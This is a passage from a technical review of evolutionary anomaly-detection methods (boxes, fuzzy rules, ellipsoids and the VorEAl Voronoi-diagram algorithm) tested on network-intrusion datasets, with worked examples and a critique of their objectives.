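González later switched to deterministic crowding, which finds many boxes in one run. It pairs parents at random and produces one child from each pair. The child replaces the parent closer to it if the child is fitter. Distance is the share of the parent's volume that lies outside the child. Suppose one parent covers the right half of the square, the other covers the top half, and their child covers everything to the right of 0.46. The child's distance is 0 from the right-hand parent, which it fully contains, and 0.46 from the top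 parent. The child is larger than the right-hand parent, so it replaces that parent, and the top box stays in the population.

The margin $v$ also lets the detector grade anomalies. González evolved separate sets of boxes with margins of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for levels 1 to 4. An input gets the highest level of any box that contains it. In the square, boxes with a margin of 0.05 can cover everything outside the region from 0.15 to 0.45 on both features, and boxes with a margin of 0.20 can cover everything outside the region from 0 to 0.6. An input at (0.47, 0.3) is then a level 1 anomaly, and one at (0.7, 0.3) is level 4. After training, the user can choose to act on every alarm, which gives an accepted area of 0.09, or only on level 4, which gives 0.36.

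### A week of network traffic with five attacks

The main experiment used traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had recorded in 1999 on a test network with simulated attacks. For each minute, González measured one computer's bytes, packets, and control-message (ICMP) packets per second. The training data came from a week without attacks, and the test data came from the following week, which included five network attacks. One version of the experiment treated each minute as an input with three features, while another joined three consecutive minutes into an input with nine features so that a detector could pick up unusual sequences as well as unusual values.

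For comparison, González stored every normal training point and flagged an input if its distance to the nearest stored point exceeded a threshold. This nearest-neighbour method, which González calls positive characterisation, is a form of positive selection. The table gives the best detection rates at a false alarm rate of at most 1%. The results for boxes are averages over ten runs.

| Method in González | Features | Detection rate | What it stores | Numbers stored |
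|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, straight-line distance | 3 | 92.8% | 5,202 points | 15,606 |
| Nearest neighbour, largest difference in any feature | 3 | 92.8% | 5,202 points | 15,606 |
| Boxes | 3 | 82.1% | about 4 rules | 24 |
| Nearest neighbour, straight-line distance | 9 | 96.4% | 5,192 points | 46,728 |
| Nearest neighbour, largest difference in any feature | 9 | 92.8% | 5,192 points | 46,728 |
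| Boxes | 9 | 87.5% | about 94 rules | 1,692 |

With nine features, the boxes needed 3.6% of the memory and caught about 49 of the 56 attack inputs, while the better nearest-neighbour version caught 54. Even at level 1, the boxes flagged only about 57 of the 5,192 test inputs, about eight of them falsely.

The detection rates are a poor measure of how many kinds of attack a method can catch. Two of the five attacks were port sweeps, in which an intruder checks a computer for open connections, and these took up 86% of the total attack time. A method could come close to the boxes' detection rate by detecting only the sweeps. The nearest-neighbour method detected all five attacks, while the boxes detected four with nine features and three with three features.

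The boxes did take less memory than the nearest-neighbour method, but clustering the training points, as Stibor and Timmis did with the digits, might have reduced that method's memory use too. Deterministic crowding reduced the number of rules from 94 to 36, with apparently similar detection. It also needed only one run of the genetic algorithm per level, whereas sequential niching needed one per box.

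### Boxes with 33 features

González also tested the boxes on the KDD Cup 1999 data, on which the V-detector had caught at most 2.66% of attacks. With the 33 numerical features and a training set of 1,474 normal connections, the boxes caught 96.0% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.9% on normal connections not used in training. The two experiments used different samples and features, so the comparison is rough, but there is a good geometric reason to expect a large gap.

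A box that spans a feature's whole range places no constraint on that feature. If no normal connection has a value above 0.4 on some feature, one box can cover everything above 0.5 on that feature, whatever the other 32 values are. That box detects any attack with a value above 0.5 on the feature, even if the attack's other values are normal. A sphere constrains every feature, because each one counts towards the distance from its centre.

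Because the search rewards volume, it favours boxes that restrict few features. A box that covers half the range of one feature and the full range of the other 32 has a volume of 0.5, while one that covers nine tenths of the range of every feature has a volume of only $0.9^{33}$, or about 0.03.

The detector still needed 699 boxes. Storing 66 limits for each box takes 46,134 numbers, which saves almost no memory compared with storing the 48,642 numbers in the training set.

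González got a much smaller detector by replacing exact limits with fuzzy ones. This version divides each feature's range into five overlapping categories from low to high, so a value can belong partly to two neighbouring ones. A rule might apply to connections where one feature is high or medium-high and another is low. The detector gives each input a degree of abnormality, so it needs no separate levels. With 14 rules, it caught 98.2% of attacks at the same false alarm rate of 1.9%. On the 1999 traffic, it used 7 rules, compared with 35 boxes. It caught more attacks than the boxes at a false alarm rate of about 2%, but the boxes did better at very low rates. González attributes the improvement partly to the coarser categories, which leave the genetic algorithm fewer possibilities to search.

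### Ellipsoids and mixed shapes

Boxes and spheres fit badly into a gap that runs diagonally. *An evolutionary algorithm to generate hyper-ellipsoid detectors for negative selection* (Shapiro, Lamont and Peterson, 2005) proposed ellipsoids, which are spheres that can be stretched and rotated. In a diagonal gap 0.2 wide, the largest circle has a radius of 0.1 and an area of 0.03. An ellipse of the same width that extends 0.4 each way along the gap has an area of 0.13, about four times as much.

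Shapiro (2005), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm to Generate Ellipsoid Detectors for Negative Selection*, the thesis behind the paper, defines the inside of an ellipsoid as all points $x$ with

$$(x-c)^{\mathsf T}\,V\Lambda V^{\mathsf T}(x-c) < 1.$$

The vector $c$ is the centre, the columns of $V$ are the directions of the axes, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\ell_i^2$, where $\ell_i$ is half the length of axis $i$. The detector tests an input by measuring its offset from the centre along each axis, dividing each offset by the matching $\ell_i$, squaring the results and adding them up. The ellipsoid's volume is the product of all the $\ell_i$ and the volume of a sphere with radius 1.

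In Shapiro's algorithm, each ellipsoid is one member of the population, and the best members together form the detector. The algorithm mutates ellipsoids by moving, stretching or rotating them, and rejects changes that make them cover normal points. It does not use crossover, because exchanging centres or axes between ellipsoids in different places would rarely produce a good one.

Shapiro and colleagues tested the method on six artificial two-dimensional problems. In four of them, the empty space consisted of one or two elliptical holes in the normal data. One or two ellipsoids covered at least 98% of this space, while 8 to 20 spheres covered between 91% and 95%. This was expected, since the holes were elliptical. The other two problems are closer to ordinary anomaly detection, because the normal data filled one or two ellipses and the empty space lay around them. In these two problems,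 12 ellipsoids covered 99.5% and 97.5% of the empty space, and 20 spheres covered 99.0% and 95.6%. Overall, they report that ellipsoids required about 50% fewer shapes than spheres.

Using fewer shapes does not necessarily save memory. A sphere in $n$ dimensions takes $n+1$ numbers and a box takes $2n$, but an ellipsoid takes at least $n(n+3)/2$, because its orientation alone requires $n(n-1)/2$. With nine features, that is 10 numbers for a sphere, 18 for a box and 54 for an ellipsoid, so half as many ellipsoids as spheres would still use 2.7 times as much memory.

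On real data the advantage was smaller. Shapiro used three features from the same 1999 network traffic, and ten ellipsoids caught 91.5% of attacks while ten spheres caught 91.6%, both without false alarms. With 50 of either shape, detection rose to about 97.5%. Shapiro compares these figures with the 87.5% that González's boxes caught, but the boxes used nine features for that result and caught 82.1% with three. Shape may not explain the difference, because the two studies also used different scaling and search algorithms.

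In the network test, ellipsoids always covered more space than the same number of spheres, yet for some numbers of shapes the spheres caught more attacks. Shapiro explains that the search rewards volume, but detection depends on where the attacks lie. The V-detector failed on network traffic for the same reason.

On the iris data with versicolor as the normal species, ten ellipsoids detected 90.8% of the samples from the other species with a 17% false alarm rate, and 31 spheres detected 90.9% with a 32% false alarm rate. The V-detector used many more spheres and detected slightly fewer anomalies, but its false alarm rate was 8.4%.

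Shapiro's experiments used at most four features, and the algorithm could not easily handle many more because it estimates overlap with a tree that repeatedly divides space into $2^n$ parts, where $n$ is the number of features. If the tree is three levels deep, going from three features to nine multiplies the memory needed by about 17 million.

*A framework for evolving multi-shaped detectors in negative selection* (Balachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2007) describes a genetic algorithm that evolves boxes, spheres and ellipsoids together. Each candidate stores genes for several shapes but activates the genes for only one, so evolution can select a shape as well as its size and position. The mixed set covered a significant part of the empty space with fewer detectors than methods that used only one kind of shape.

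### Spheres and cubes in eleven dimensions

*Detector Design Considerations in High-Dimensional Artificial Immune Systems* is a 2012 thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology. Its author, Bindewald, compared spheres, cubes and a hybrid shape on the KDD Cup data to measure how much the choice of shape matters as features are added. An input lies inside the hybrid if, for each pair of features, it falls within a circle around the centre. The algorithm placed shapes of a fixed size at random, rather than evolving them, and kept those that contained none of 5,000 normal training points.

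The table shows the average detection rate at each shape's best setting. The last column is the share of the variance in detection rates across all settings accounted for by shape.

| Features | Spheres | Cubes | Hybrid | Variance due to shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 87.8% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 64.3% |
| 11 | 7.9% | 92.4% | 93.3% | 85.8% |

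In these results, false alarm rates were at most 0.2% for spheres and cubes and at most 2.1% for hybrids. Cubes and hybrids performed about equally well, so the growing effect of shape comes almost entirely from the failure of the spheres.

The design put the spheres at a large disadvantage in volume. Bindewald calculated how many spheres would have a total volume 2, 8 or 16 times that of the input space, ignoring overlap, and then used the same number of cubes and hybrids. But in 11 dimensions, a cube has about 1,090 times the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside it. The spheres did best with about 45,000 shapes, when their volumes added up to 16 times that of the input space. The same number of cubes had a total volume of about 17,000 times the input space, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shape from the effect of volume. This matters less to someone designing a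 system with limited memory, since memory was what capped the number of shapes.

The figure of 86% also depends on the range of sizes in the experiment. With two features, the largest radius was about 19 times the smallest, and size accounted for 91% of the variance. With 11 features, memory limits left only radii between 0.38 and 0.5, so size could have little effect. Bindewald also used the attack data to decide which features to include first, which a true one-class detector could not do.

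### Favoured directions and readable rules

A cube extends further towards its corners than towards its faces, an effect Bindewald calls feature bias. In $n$ dimensions, the ratio of the two distances is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.4 in a square and 3.3 in 11 dimensions. For example, a square that extends 0.1 from its centre along each feature contains a point that differs from the centre by 0.09 on both features, at a distance of 0.127, but excludes a closer point that differs by 0.11 on only one. Bindewald designed the hybrid partly to reduce this bias, but its detection rates were too similar to those of the cubes to show any benefit.

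The bias appeared in González's experiment. The boxes' abnormality levels agreed with straight-line distance to the nearest normal point for only 20.8% of the unusual inputs. They agreed for 50.3% when distance meant the largest difference in any single feature, because the points within a given distance of a centre then form a cube. With deterministic crowding, this agreement rose to about 88%. A detector built from boxes therefore scores an input mainly by its most unusual feature, and may miss an anomaly that is slightly unusual in many features at once.

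Boxes also cover empty space inefficiently when features rise and fall together. Suppose the normal data form a thin band along the diagonal of the square, leaving an empty triangle on each side. The largest box that fits in one triangle covers half of it. Filling the remaining gaps with the largest boxes that fit raises coverage to 75% with three boxes in total and 87.5% with seven. The smallest gaps lie beside the normal data, so anomalies that break the usual relationship only slightly are the hardest to catch.

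In return, a box's alarms are easier to interpret. If a rule limits only the packet rate, to between 0.6 and 1, its alarm means that the computer is handling unusually many packets. An operator can check that explanation and delete the rule if the traffic turns out to be harmless. A sphere provides only a centre and a radius across all the features, and a rotated ellipsoid is even harder to interpret. González lists extracting meaningful knowledge as one of the reasons for using rules. The advantage is greatest when the rules are few and short. An operator could read 14 fuzzy rules in a few minutes, but 699 boxes with up to 66 limits each would be little easier to understand than the training data.

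## Labelling the whole space with evolved Voronoi diagrams: the VorEAl algorithm

A detector that covers space with spheres, boxes or ellipsoids leaves gaps, and it accepts any input that falls into a gap. VorEAl, the Voronoi diagram-based evolutionary algorithm of Martí and colleagues, leaves no gaps because it labels every point of input space as either normal or anomalous. Choosing good labels is then difficult in regions with no training data to check them against.

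A Voronoi diagram divides a space into cells around a set of points called sites. Each cell contains all the points closer to its site than to any other site. The border between two neighbouring cells lies halfway between their sites, at right angles to the line joining them. In VorEAl, every site has a label that applies to its whole cell, so the detector classifies an input by finding the nearest site and returning its label.

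In the earlier unit square example, where every normal point lies between 0.2 and 0.4 on both features, five sites describe the box exactly. The normal site is at (0.3, 0.3), and the anomaly sites are at (0.5, 0.3), (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.1). The border between the cells of the normal site and (0.5, 0.3) is the right edge of the box, and the other three anomaly sites produce the other edges. The four anomaly cells share the remaining area of 0.96. An input at (0.9, 0.05) is nearest to (0.5, 0.3), so the detector flags it.

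Storing a site takes $n+1$ numbers ($n$ coordinates and a label), as many as storing a sphere. Enclosing a box in this way takes $2n+1$ sites, or 83 with 41 features. A normal cell can have fewer sides, but it needs at least $n+1$ anomaly sites around it to be closed off in every direction.

### A representation from mechanical engineering

Schoenauer, one of VorEAl's designers, had used labelled sites two decades earlier to find hidden flaws in solid objects. *Mechanical inclusions identification by evolutionary computation* (Schoenauer, Kallel and Jouve, 1996) describes an evolutionary algorithm for working out how two materials, such as steel and slag, are arranged inside a structure from the way it deforms under load. The algorithm generated possible arrangements, simulated how each would deform, and favoured those whose deformation came closest to the reference measurements.

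Most earlier work on a related design problem divided the structure into a mesh and used one bit for each element. Schoenauer and colleagues used a mesh of 24 by 24 elements, or 576 bits. Doubling the resolution would take 2,304 bits, and a three-dimensional mesh far more. Longer bit strings need larger populations and more generations, so the search soon becomes impractical. The length of a list of labelled sites, however, does not depend on the mesh, and evolution can put many sites where the border is complicated and few elsewhere.

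They also tried a "holes" representation, in which rectangles or triangles of one material lie on a background of the other, and the choice of background affected their results. A covering detector works the same way, with "normal" as the background. A Voronoi diagram has no background, so neither label is the default.

In tests on four simulated structures, the bit representation did worse than the others on three and about equally well on the fourth. The Voronoi representation was the best overall, although rectangles had a lower median error on one structure. On an easy structure, it found the exact arrangement in 3 of 10 runs. All four structures were two-dimensional, so we can't tell from these tests how well the representation works with many features.

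Schoenauer and colleagues note that each site's effect depends strongly on its neighbours, a dependence geneticists call epistasis. In the five-site diagram, moving the anomaly site at (0.5, 0.3) left by 0.02 moves the right edge of the normal cell left by 0.01. The cell loses 5% of its area, and the detector starts to flag the normal points in the lost strip. Moving the normal site instead shifts or tilts all four edges. Deleting the normal site is worse, because the anomaly cells then cover the whole box.

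### Changing and combining diagrams

VorEAl starts with a population of random diagrams. Mutation selects each site in a diagram with probability 0.5. It changes each coordinate of a selected site with probability 0.5 and switches a site's label with probability 0.1. It then adds a random site with probability 0.2 and removes one with probability 0.1. Martí and colleagues chose these values with a grid search on a smaller problem, and limited each diagram to between 20 and 100 sites.

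With these settings, one mutation changes about 30 of the 120 coordinates in a diagram with 60 sites and two features. A mutation is also twice as likely to add a site as to remove one, so without selection a diagram would gain about one site every ten mutations until it reached the limit.

With so many coordinates moving, the size of each move matters a great deal. VorEAl uses self-adaptive mutation, in which every coordinate $x$ has its own step size $\sigma$, and both evolve. The usual form of the rule is

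$$x \leftarrow x + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \sigma\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)},$$

where each $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is a separate random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. VorEAl sets $\eta$ to 0.5, so a step size typically grows or shrinks by a factor of up to 1.65 at a time. (The equation in the paper multiplies the whole coordinate by $\sigma$, which would move a coordinate of 0.6 with a step size of 0.1 to somewhere around 0.06. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes an ordinary Gaussian mutation.)

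Selection acts on the step sizes indirectly. If a site already forms a good border, large moves usually spoil the diagram, so the diagrams that survive tend to have small step sizes for that site. A badly placed site can keep a large step size, so mutation can continue to try distant positions for it. The 1996 algorithm set the amount of mutation by the fitness of the whole solution, changing good solutions slightly and poor ones more. That rule needs a single fitness score, which VorEAl does not have.

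A site's cell depends on its neighbours (epistasis), so a site moved from one diagram to another would have a different cell. VorEAl's crossover therefore exchanges whole regions. It cuts both parents with the same random hyperplane (a straight line in two dimensions). One child gets the first parent's sites from one side and the second parent's sites from the other, and a second child gets the remaining sites. If either parent has no sites on one side, the algorithm draws another hyperplane.

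Suppose one parent has 40 sites, with 10 to the left of the line, and the other has 60, with 35 to the left. One child then has 10 + 25 = 35 sites and the other has 35 + 30 = 65. Cells far from the line stay the same, and those beside it change shape because they have new neighbours.

### Three objectives based on volume

*VorAIS*, by the same four researchers, describes VorEAl's predecessor, which evolved diagrams to improve accuracy, recall and specificity. If anomalies are the class to detect, recall is the detection rate and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. All three measures depend only on how the detector labels training points, so changing the label of a cell that contains no training points does not affect them.

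VorEAl adds objectives that depend on volume. For cell $i$, let $v_i$ be its volume, $k_i$ the number of training points in it, and $h_i$ the volume of their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them.

The compactness of a diagram is the sum

$$C = \sum_{i:\,k_i>n} \frac{h_i}{v_i}.$$

A cell of volume 0.25 whose points have a hull of volume 0.20 adds 0.8. If the cell grows to 0.50 without gaining any points, it adds only 0.4. In $n$ dimensions, a cell with $n$ points or fewer adds nothing, because their hull has no volume.

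Martí and colleagues suggest that counting the points in each cell might improve this measure. Their multiplicative compactness is

$$C_{\text{mult}} = \sum_{i:\,k_i>n} (k_i-n)\,\frac{h_i}{v_i}.$$

If the cell of volume 0.25 contains 12 points in two dimensions, it now adds $10 \times 0.8 = 8$.

The remaining objective, empty volume, is meant to encourage anomaly cells with no training points in them:

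$$EV = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{anomaly}} \frac{v_i}{1+2\ln(k_i+1)}.$$

An anomaly cell of volume 0.3 adds 0.3 when empty, 0.126 with one training point, and 0.052 with ten. Removing the last point from the cell adds 0.174, more than twice the 0.074 gained by removing the nine before it. Selection therefore strongly favours clearing the last few points out of an almost empty cell.

When every anomaly cell is empty, $EV$ is the total volume the detector flags. Under a uniform reference measure, maximising $EV$ is the same as minimising the accepted volume, which is the objective behind the minimum-volume set. VorEAl therefore also relies on the uniform assumption.

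### What each objective rewards on its own

Martí and colleagues test combinations of these objectives but do not analyse what each one rewards. The examples below follow from the formulas alone and are not from their paper.

Take the five-site diagram and suppose that the training data are 96 normal points, spread uniformly over the box. Their hull fills about 88% of the box on average. Changing only the labels gives these scores:

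| Labels | Accuracy | Compactness | Multiplicative compactness | Empty volume | Accepted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five normal | 100% | 0.88 | 82 | 0 | 1 |
| Box normal, other four anomalous | 100% | 0.88 | 82 | 0.960 | 0.04 |
| All five anomalous | 0% | 0.88 | 82 | 0.964 | 0 |

Neither form of compactness depends on the labels. Accuracy rules out the last detector but does not distinguish between the first two, so a search that uses only accuracy and compactness does not favour the detector that encloses the data over the one that accepts everything. Empty volume distinguishes them, because relabelling an empty normal cell as anomalous increases the empty volume by the volume of that cell.

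However, the empty-volume score on its own is highest when every cell is labelled "anomaly". A cell with training points adds to the score only if it is labelled anomalous, so relabelling a normal cell always raises the score. In the table, flagging all 96 normal points raises it by 0.004. Neither of the last two detectors dominates the other, so both can be on the Pareto front.

Empty volume is easy to raise by switching labels, but raising compactness requires moving several borders together. This difference could be one cause of the early loss of diversity that *Progressively Adding Objectives* reports.

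Compactness has a different weakness. It favours splitting the normal data among several cells, because each cell can contribute up to 1 to the total. The next table shows the same box divided into 1, 4 or 16 equal normal cells. Extra anomaly sites outside the box keep its edges in place, so the detector accepts exactly the same inputs in all three cases.

| Normal cells | Points in each | Average share of cell inside hull | Compactness | Multiplicative compactness |
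|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0.877 | 0.88 | 82 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.667 | 2.67 | 59 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.276 | 4.42 | 18 |

With 16 cells, the hulls fit their cells much less tightly, yet compactness is five times as high. Multiplicative compactness reverses the order because it subtracts $n$ points from each cell's weight and because small samples have small hulls. It therefore favours fewer cells with more points in each, which also leaves more of the 100 sites to describe the border.

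The weighting favours large clusters of normal data over small ones. Suppose that in two dimensions one cell holds a cluster of 950 points and another a cluster of 50. Raising the first cell's ratio from 0.80 to 0.86 adds 57, while enclosing the small cluster perfectly can add at most 48. The evolved diagram may therefore fit an uncommon kind of normal behaviour poorly, although false alarms there would still reduce accuracy.

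Both versions also treat empty space inside a hull as if it contained data. If the normal points form a ring near the edges of the square, their hull fills almost the whole square. One normal cell covering the square then has a compactness close to 1 and perfect accuracy, even though the middle is empty. An anomaly cell inside the ring would raise the empty volume, which counteracts this effect.

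Empty volume can also rise without any change in the detector's decisions. For example, an anomaly cell of volume 0.3 that contains ten known anomalies adds only 0.052, because the formula counts all training points, whatever their true class. If an extra site splits it into two anomaly cells, one of volume 0.02 that contains all ten points and an empty one of volume 0.28, the detector flags the same inputs as before, but the two cells together add 0.283.

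### Selection and the voting committee

VorEAl uses NSGA-II's non-dominated sorting to choose which diagrams survive each generation. Martí and colleagues ran the algorithm for 500 generations with a population of 100.

The experiments compared four sets of objectives: accuracy and compactness, accuracy and multiplicative compactness, and each of these pairs with empty volume added. With three objectives, the sort eliminates useless detectors such as the one in the table that accepts everything, because the detector that encloses the data has the same accuracy and compactness and more empty volume. Without empty volume, the two detectors tie, so selection can keep either.

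The final population can still contain bad detectors, including ones that flag every input. VorEAl therefore forms a committee of the five most accurate diagrams (5% of the population). The committee classifies each input by majority vote.

Voting can remove errors that the members do not share. If each of the five wrongly accepted 10% of the empty space and their errors were independent, at least three would be wrong in only 0.9% of it. But diagrams from the same population often share ancestors, and therefore sites, so the real benefit is probably much smaller.

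VorEAl accepts labelled examples of both classes, so it is not strictly a one-class method. Choosing its committee by accuracy alone is risky when the training data contain little information about anomalies. Martí and colleagues note that anomalies are usually the minority, which biases accuracy towards the normal class. With 95 normal points and five anomalies, a detector that labels everything normal is 95% accurate. It would rank above one that catches all five anomalies but raises six false alarms, which is 94% accurate.

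With only normal data, many diagrams may reach 100% accuracy, and the committee rule then does not distinguish between them. The volume objectives influence which diagrams survive, but not this final selection. A designer could break ties by empty volume, favouring the detectors that accept the least space.

### Bounding the outer cells

A cell at the edge of a Voronoi diagram has no outer border. Without the square's boundary, all four anomaly cells in the five-site example would extend forever, so their volume and the diagram's empty volume would be infinite. The formulas therefore require a bounded region, and the natural choice is the cube that contains the scaled features.

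*Voronoi Density Estimator for High-Dimensional Data* (Polianskii, Marchetti et al., 2022) discusses this problem in a related method. A Voronoi density estimator uses the data points as sites and estimates a low density where cells are large. High-dimensional data often lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, so most of the space is empty and most cells are unbounded. The usual remedy is to cut the cells off at a fixed boundary, but the estimates then depend heavily on its position.

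VorEAl's objectives depend on the boundary in the same way. If the boundary of the unit square moves out by 0.5 on each side, the total area rises from 1 to 4 and the five-site detector's empty volume rises from 0.96 to 3.96, although nothing changes near the data. A diagram can then make up for a gap beside the normal box by flagging slightly more of the distant space. Compactness also changes, because any normal cell that reaches the boundary grows while its hull stays the same.

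Polianskii and colleagues replace the fixed boundary with a Gaussian weight around each site, so distant parts of a cell contribute little to its volume. Doing the same in VorEAl would make every volume finite but would also change the assumed distribution of anomalies. Evolution could then raise the empty volume by moving the sites, even if the detector's decisions stayed the same.

### Computing volumes with many features

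The detector runs quickly with any number of features, because finding the nearest of 100 sites takes only 100 distance calculations. Its accuracy is quick to compute for the same reason. Volumes take far longer to compute, because an exact calculation requires the corners and faces of every cell.

The maximum size of a Voronoi diagram in $n$ dimensions grows in proportion to the number of sites raised to the power $n/2$, rounded up, as Glisse (2021) recalls in *Lower bound on the Voronoi diagram of lines in $\mathbb{R}^d$*. When there are many sites, doubling their number can therefore multiply the size of the diagram by 2 in two dimensions, by 32 in ten dimensions, and by about two million in 41 dimensions.

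*Voronoi Graph* (2024) puts the practical limit for exact diagrams at around ten dimensions. Smaller sets of sites are easier, and the paper gives 100 sites in nine dimensions as an example that is still feasible. VorEAl also allows up to 100 sites, but it needs the volumes of every new diagram. If each of its 500 generations produces 100 offspring, one run requires 50,000 diagrams.

Voronoi density estimation had the same problem. According to *An Efficient and Continuous Voronoi Density Estimator* (2022), the original estimator did not extend to high dimensions because calculating volumes took too much computation and many cells were unbounded. The paper proposes a version that needs no volumes. VorEAl cannot avoid them so easily, because its extra objectives measure volume.

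Polianskii and colleagues estimate volumes by sending rays out from each site. For a site $p$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, the distance to the edge of the cell is

$$\ell(u) = \min_{q}\ \frac{\lVert q-p\rVert^2}{2\,u\cdot(q-p)},$$

where $q$ runs over the other sites that lie in the forward direction, meaning that $u\cdot(q-p)$ is positive. For a cell in the unit cube, a ray must also stop if it reaches the cube's surface first. With a uniform measure, the cell's volume is the average of $\ell(u)^n$ over all directions, multiplied by the volume of a sphere of radius 1.

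In the five-site diagram, a ray from (0.3, 0.3) towards (0.5, 0.3) travels $0.04/0.4 = 0.1$ before it reaches the edge of the box. A diagonal ray travels 0.141. The four straight and four diagonal directions give an average squared distance of 0.015, so the estimated area is $0.015\pi$, or 0.047. The true area is 0.04, and many random directions would give a closer estimate.

For 100 sites, 1,000 directions and 41 features, this method takes about 15 million basic operations per diagram, which is manageable. A precise estimate is harder to get because the method raises distances to the 41st power. A direction in which the edge is 10% further away counts about 50 times as much, so a few long rays can dominate the estimate.

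A designer could instead estimate empty volume by Monte Carlo, assigning each random point to its nearest site, but this doesn't work for small cells. With 41 features, a normal cell that spans half of each feature's range has a volume of about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, so practically no random points would land in it. This matters because calculating the cell's compactness requires dividing by its volume.

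Even an exact value of empty volume would be a poor guide with so many features. A normal cell that spans 90% of every feature's range fills only 1.3% of the 41-dimensional cube, so the diagram scores 0.987 if all the other cells are anomalous and empty. Shrinking the normal cell to half of every range would exclude many unusual inputs that the larger cell accepts, but it would raise the score by at most 0.013. The V-detector had the same difficulty with network traffic.

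Convex hulls also make compactness unreliable in high dimensions, because a hull needs an enormous number of points to fill the region they were drawn from. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a 1992 theorem about points drawn uniformly from a cube. When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, the hull fills almost none of the cube if there are clearly fewer than $2.14^n$ points, and almost all of it if there are clearly more. That threshold is about 2,000 points in ten dimensions and 35 trillion in 41. With any realistic sample in 41 dimensions, even a cell that fits the normal region perfectly would have a compactness close to zero.

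If all the points in a cell have the same value on one feature, their hull has zero volume and the cell adds nothing to either form of compactness. This is likely in network records, where many features are zero for most connections. The minimum of $n+1$ points per cell is also restrictive when there are many features. With 41 features and 100 training points, at most two cells can meet it.

Martí and colleagues were working on approximate volumes to reduce computation time. Faster estimates would allow VorEAl to run with more features, but compactness would still be close to zero for most cells, so evolution would have little to select on. A designer could replace each hull with a shape that needs fewer points, such as the smallest box around the data. The box would still be flat if a feature never varied, so the designer would also have to drop constant features or give the box a minimum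 width.

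## What the VorEAl experiments showed

Martí and colleagues first applied evolved Voronoi diagrams to anomaly detection without any volume objectives. *VorAIS* reports tests of that earlier algorithm on standard classification problems and then on NSL-KDD, a version of the KDD Cup 1999 network data without the duplicate records. On NSL-KDD, the algorithm compared favourably with other methods from the immune-system literature. That result is hard to judge because methods in that literature vary widely in performance. On the original KDD Cup data, for example, the V-detector missed nearly all the attacks, while González's fuzzy rules caught nearly all of them.

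VorAIS could handle the 41 features of the network data because its objectives (accuracy, recall and specificity) only require finding the site nearest to each training point. However, these three objectives contain only two objectives' worth of information. If a fraction $\pi$ of the training points are anomalies, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{specificity}.$$

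Including accuracy as an objective leaves the Pareto front unchanged, because a diagram that is at least as good as another on recall and specificity is also at least as good on accuracy. All three objectives are useful only with labelled anomalies. With normal data alone, recall is undefined, accuracy equals specificity, and a diagram that accepts everything scores perfectly on both.

### Six problems in two dimensions

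Martí and colleagues tested VorEAl, which added the volume objectives, on six artificial problems with two features each. They chose these problems because they are hard to solve but easy to plot. In one, two spirals wind around each other. In others, a crescent curves beside a disc, or one cluster surrounds another.

Each training set contained labelled normal and anomalous points. Martí and colleagues added random anomalies to the test sets, scattered over the areas where the training set had no points. A detector thus had to recognise both anomalies like those it had trained on and anomalies unlike any training point.

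They compared four versions of VorEAl, which used these objectives:

- accuracy and compactness
- accuracy, compactness and empty volume
- accuracy and multiplicative compactness
- accuracy, multiplicative compactness and empty volume

Martí and colleagues compared VorEAl with negative selection using spheres of varying size, negative selection using boxes, a one-class SVM, and naive Bayes, an ordinary two-class classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. Negative selection normally ignores known anomalies, so they made the comparison fairer by using the anomalies in the training data to add more covering shapes.

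Martí and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times and used the same VorEAl settings for all six problems. Eight methods make 28 pairs for each problem and performance measure. If all the methods were equally good and the 28 tests were independent, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 76% of the time. They used the Bergmann–Hommel procedure, which adjusts for the number of comparisons to limit this chance to 5%.

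The version with accuracy, multiplicative compactness and empty volume gave the best results overall. Martí and colleagues conclude this from box plots of the scores and a summary of the significance tests. They say this version was "generally" better, so it may not have been better on every problem.

A statistically significant difference can be small. If each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, then with 50 runs per method, an average difference of one point is five standard errors, enough to pass almost any significance test. Repeated runs on the same six problems also measure only the random variation in the evolutionary search, so they can't show how often VorEAl would win on other problems.

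### Which objectives earned the improvement

The result fits the formulas. Without empty volume, nothing in the search favors labeling an empty cell as anomalous, so chance largely decides its label. New sites get random labels, so about half of the empty cells should be labeled "normal". The committee of five diagrams does not help, because a majority of five random labels is "normal" half the time.

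The contribution of compactness is less clear because every version of VorEAl in the experiment used one of its two forms. A version with only accuracy and empty volume would already favour a detector that encloses the normal data over one that accepts everything, and it would avoid computing convex hulls, which become useless with many features. Multiplicative compactness may have helped by discouraging the search from splitting the normal data among many cells, but only a run without it could confirm this.

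The comparison also left out VorAIS, which would have shown directly how much the volume objectives added to the earlier algorithm. Martí and colleagues ask whether more objectives produce better detectors in an acceptable amount of computing time. Their results show whether the detectors improved, but the paper reports no running times, so the question about computing time remains open.

The experiments also did not compare VorEAl with the strongest methods available for this kind of test. Naive Bayes assigns each input to the class that fits it better, even when neither fits well. If it models each feature with a Gaussian and the normal data are more spread out than the known anomalies, it will tend to accept inputs far from both as normal. The one-class SVM rejects distant inputs, but its standard form learns only from normal data, while VorEAl also used the labelled anomalies.

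A simple alternative could have used both kinds of information by flagging any input further than some threshold from every training point, and giving every other input the label of its nearest training point. This is a Voronoi diagram with every training point as a site and a limit on how far each cell extends. It would probably do well with two features and plenty of data, and it needs no evolutionary algorithm. VorEAl's advantage would be that its committee of five diagrams stores at most 500 sites, however large the training set is.

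### Known anomalies and random test points

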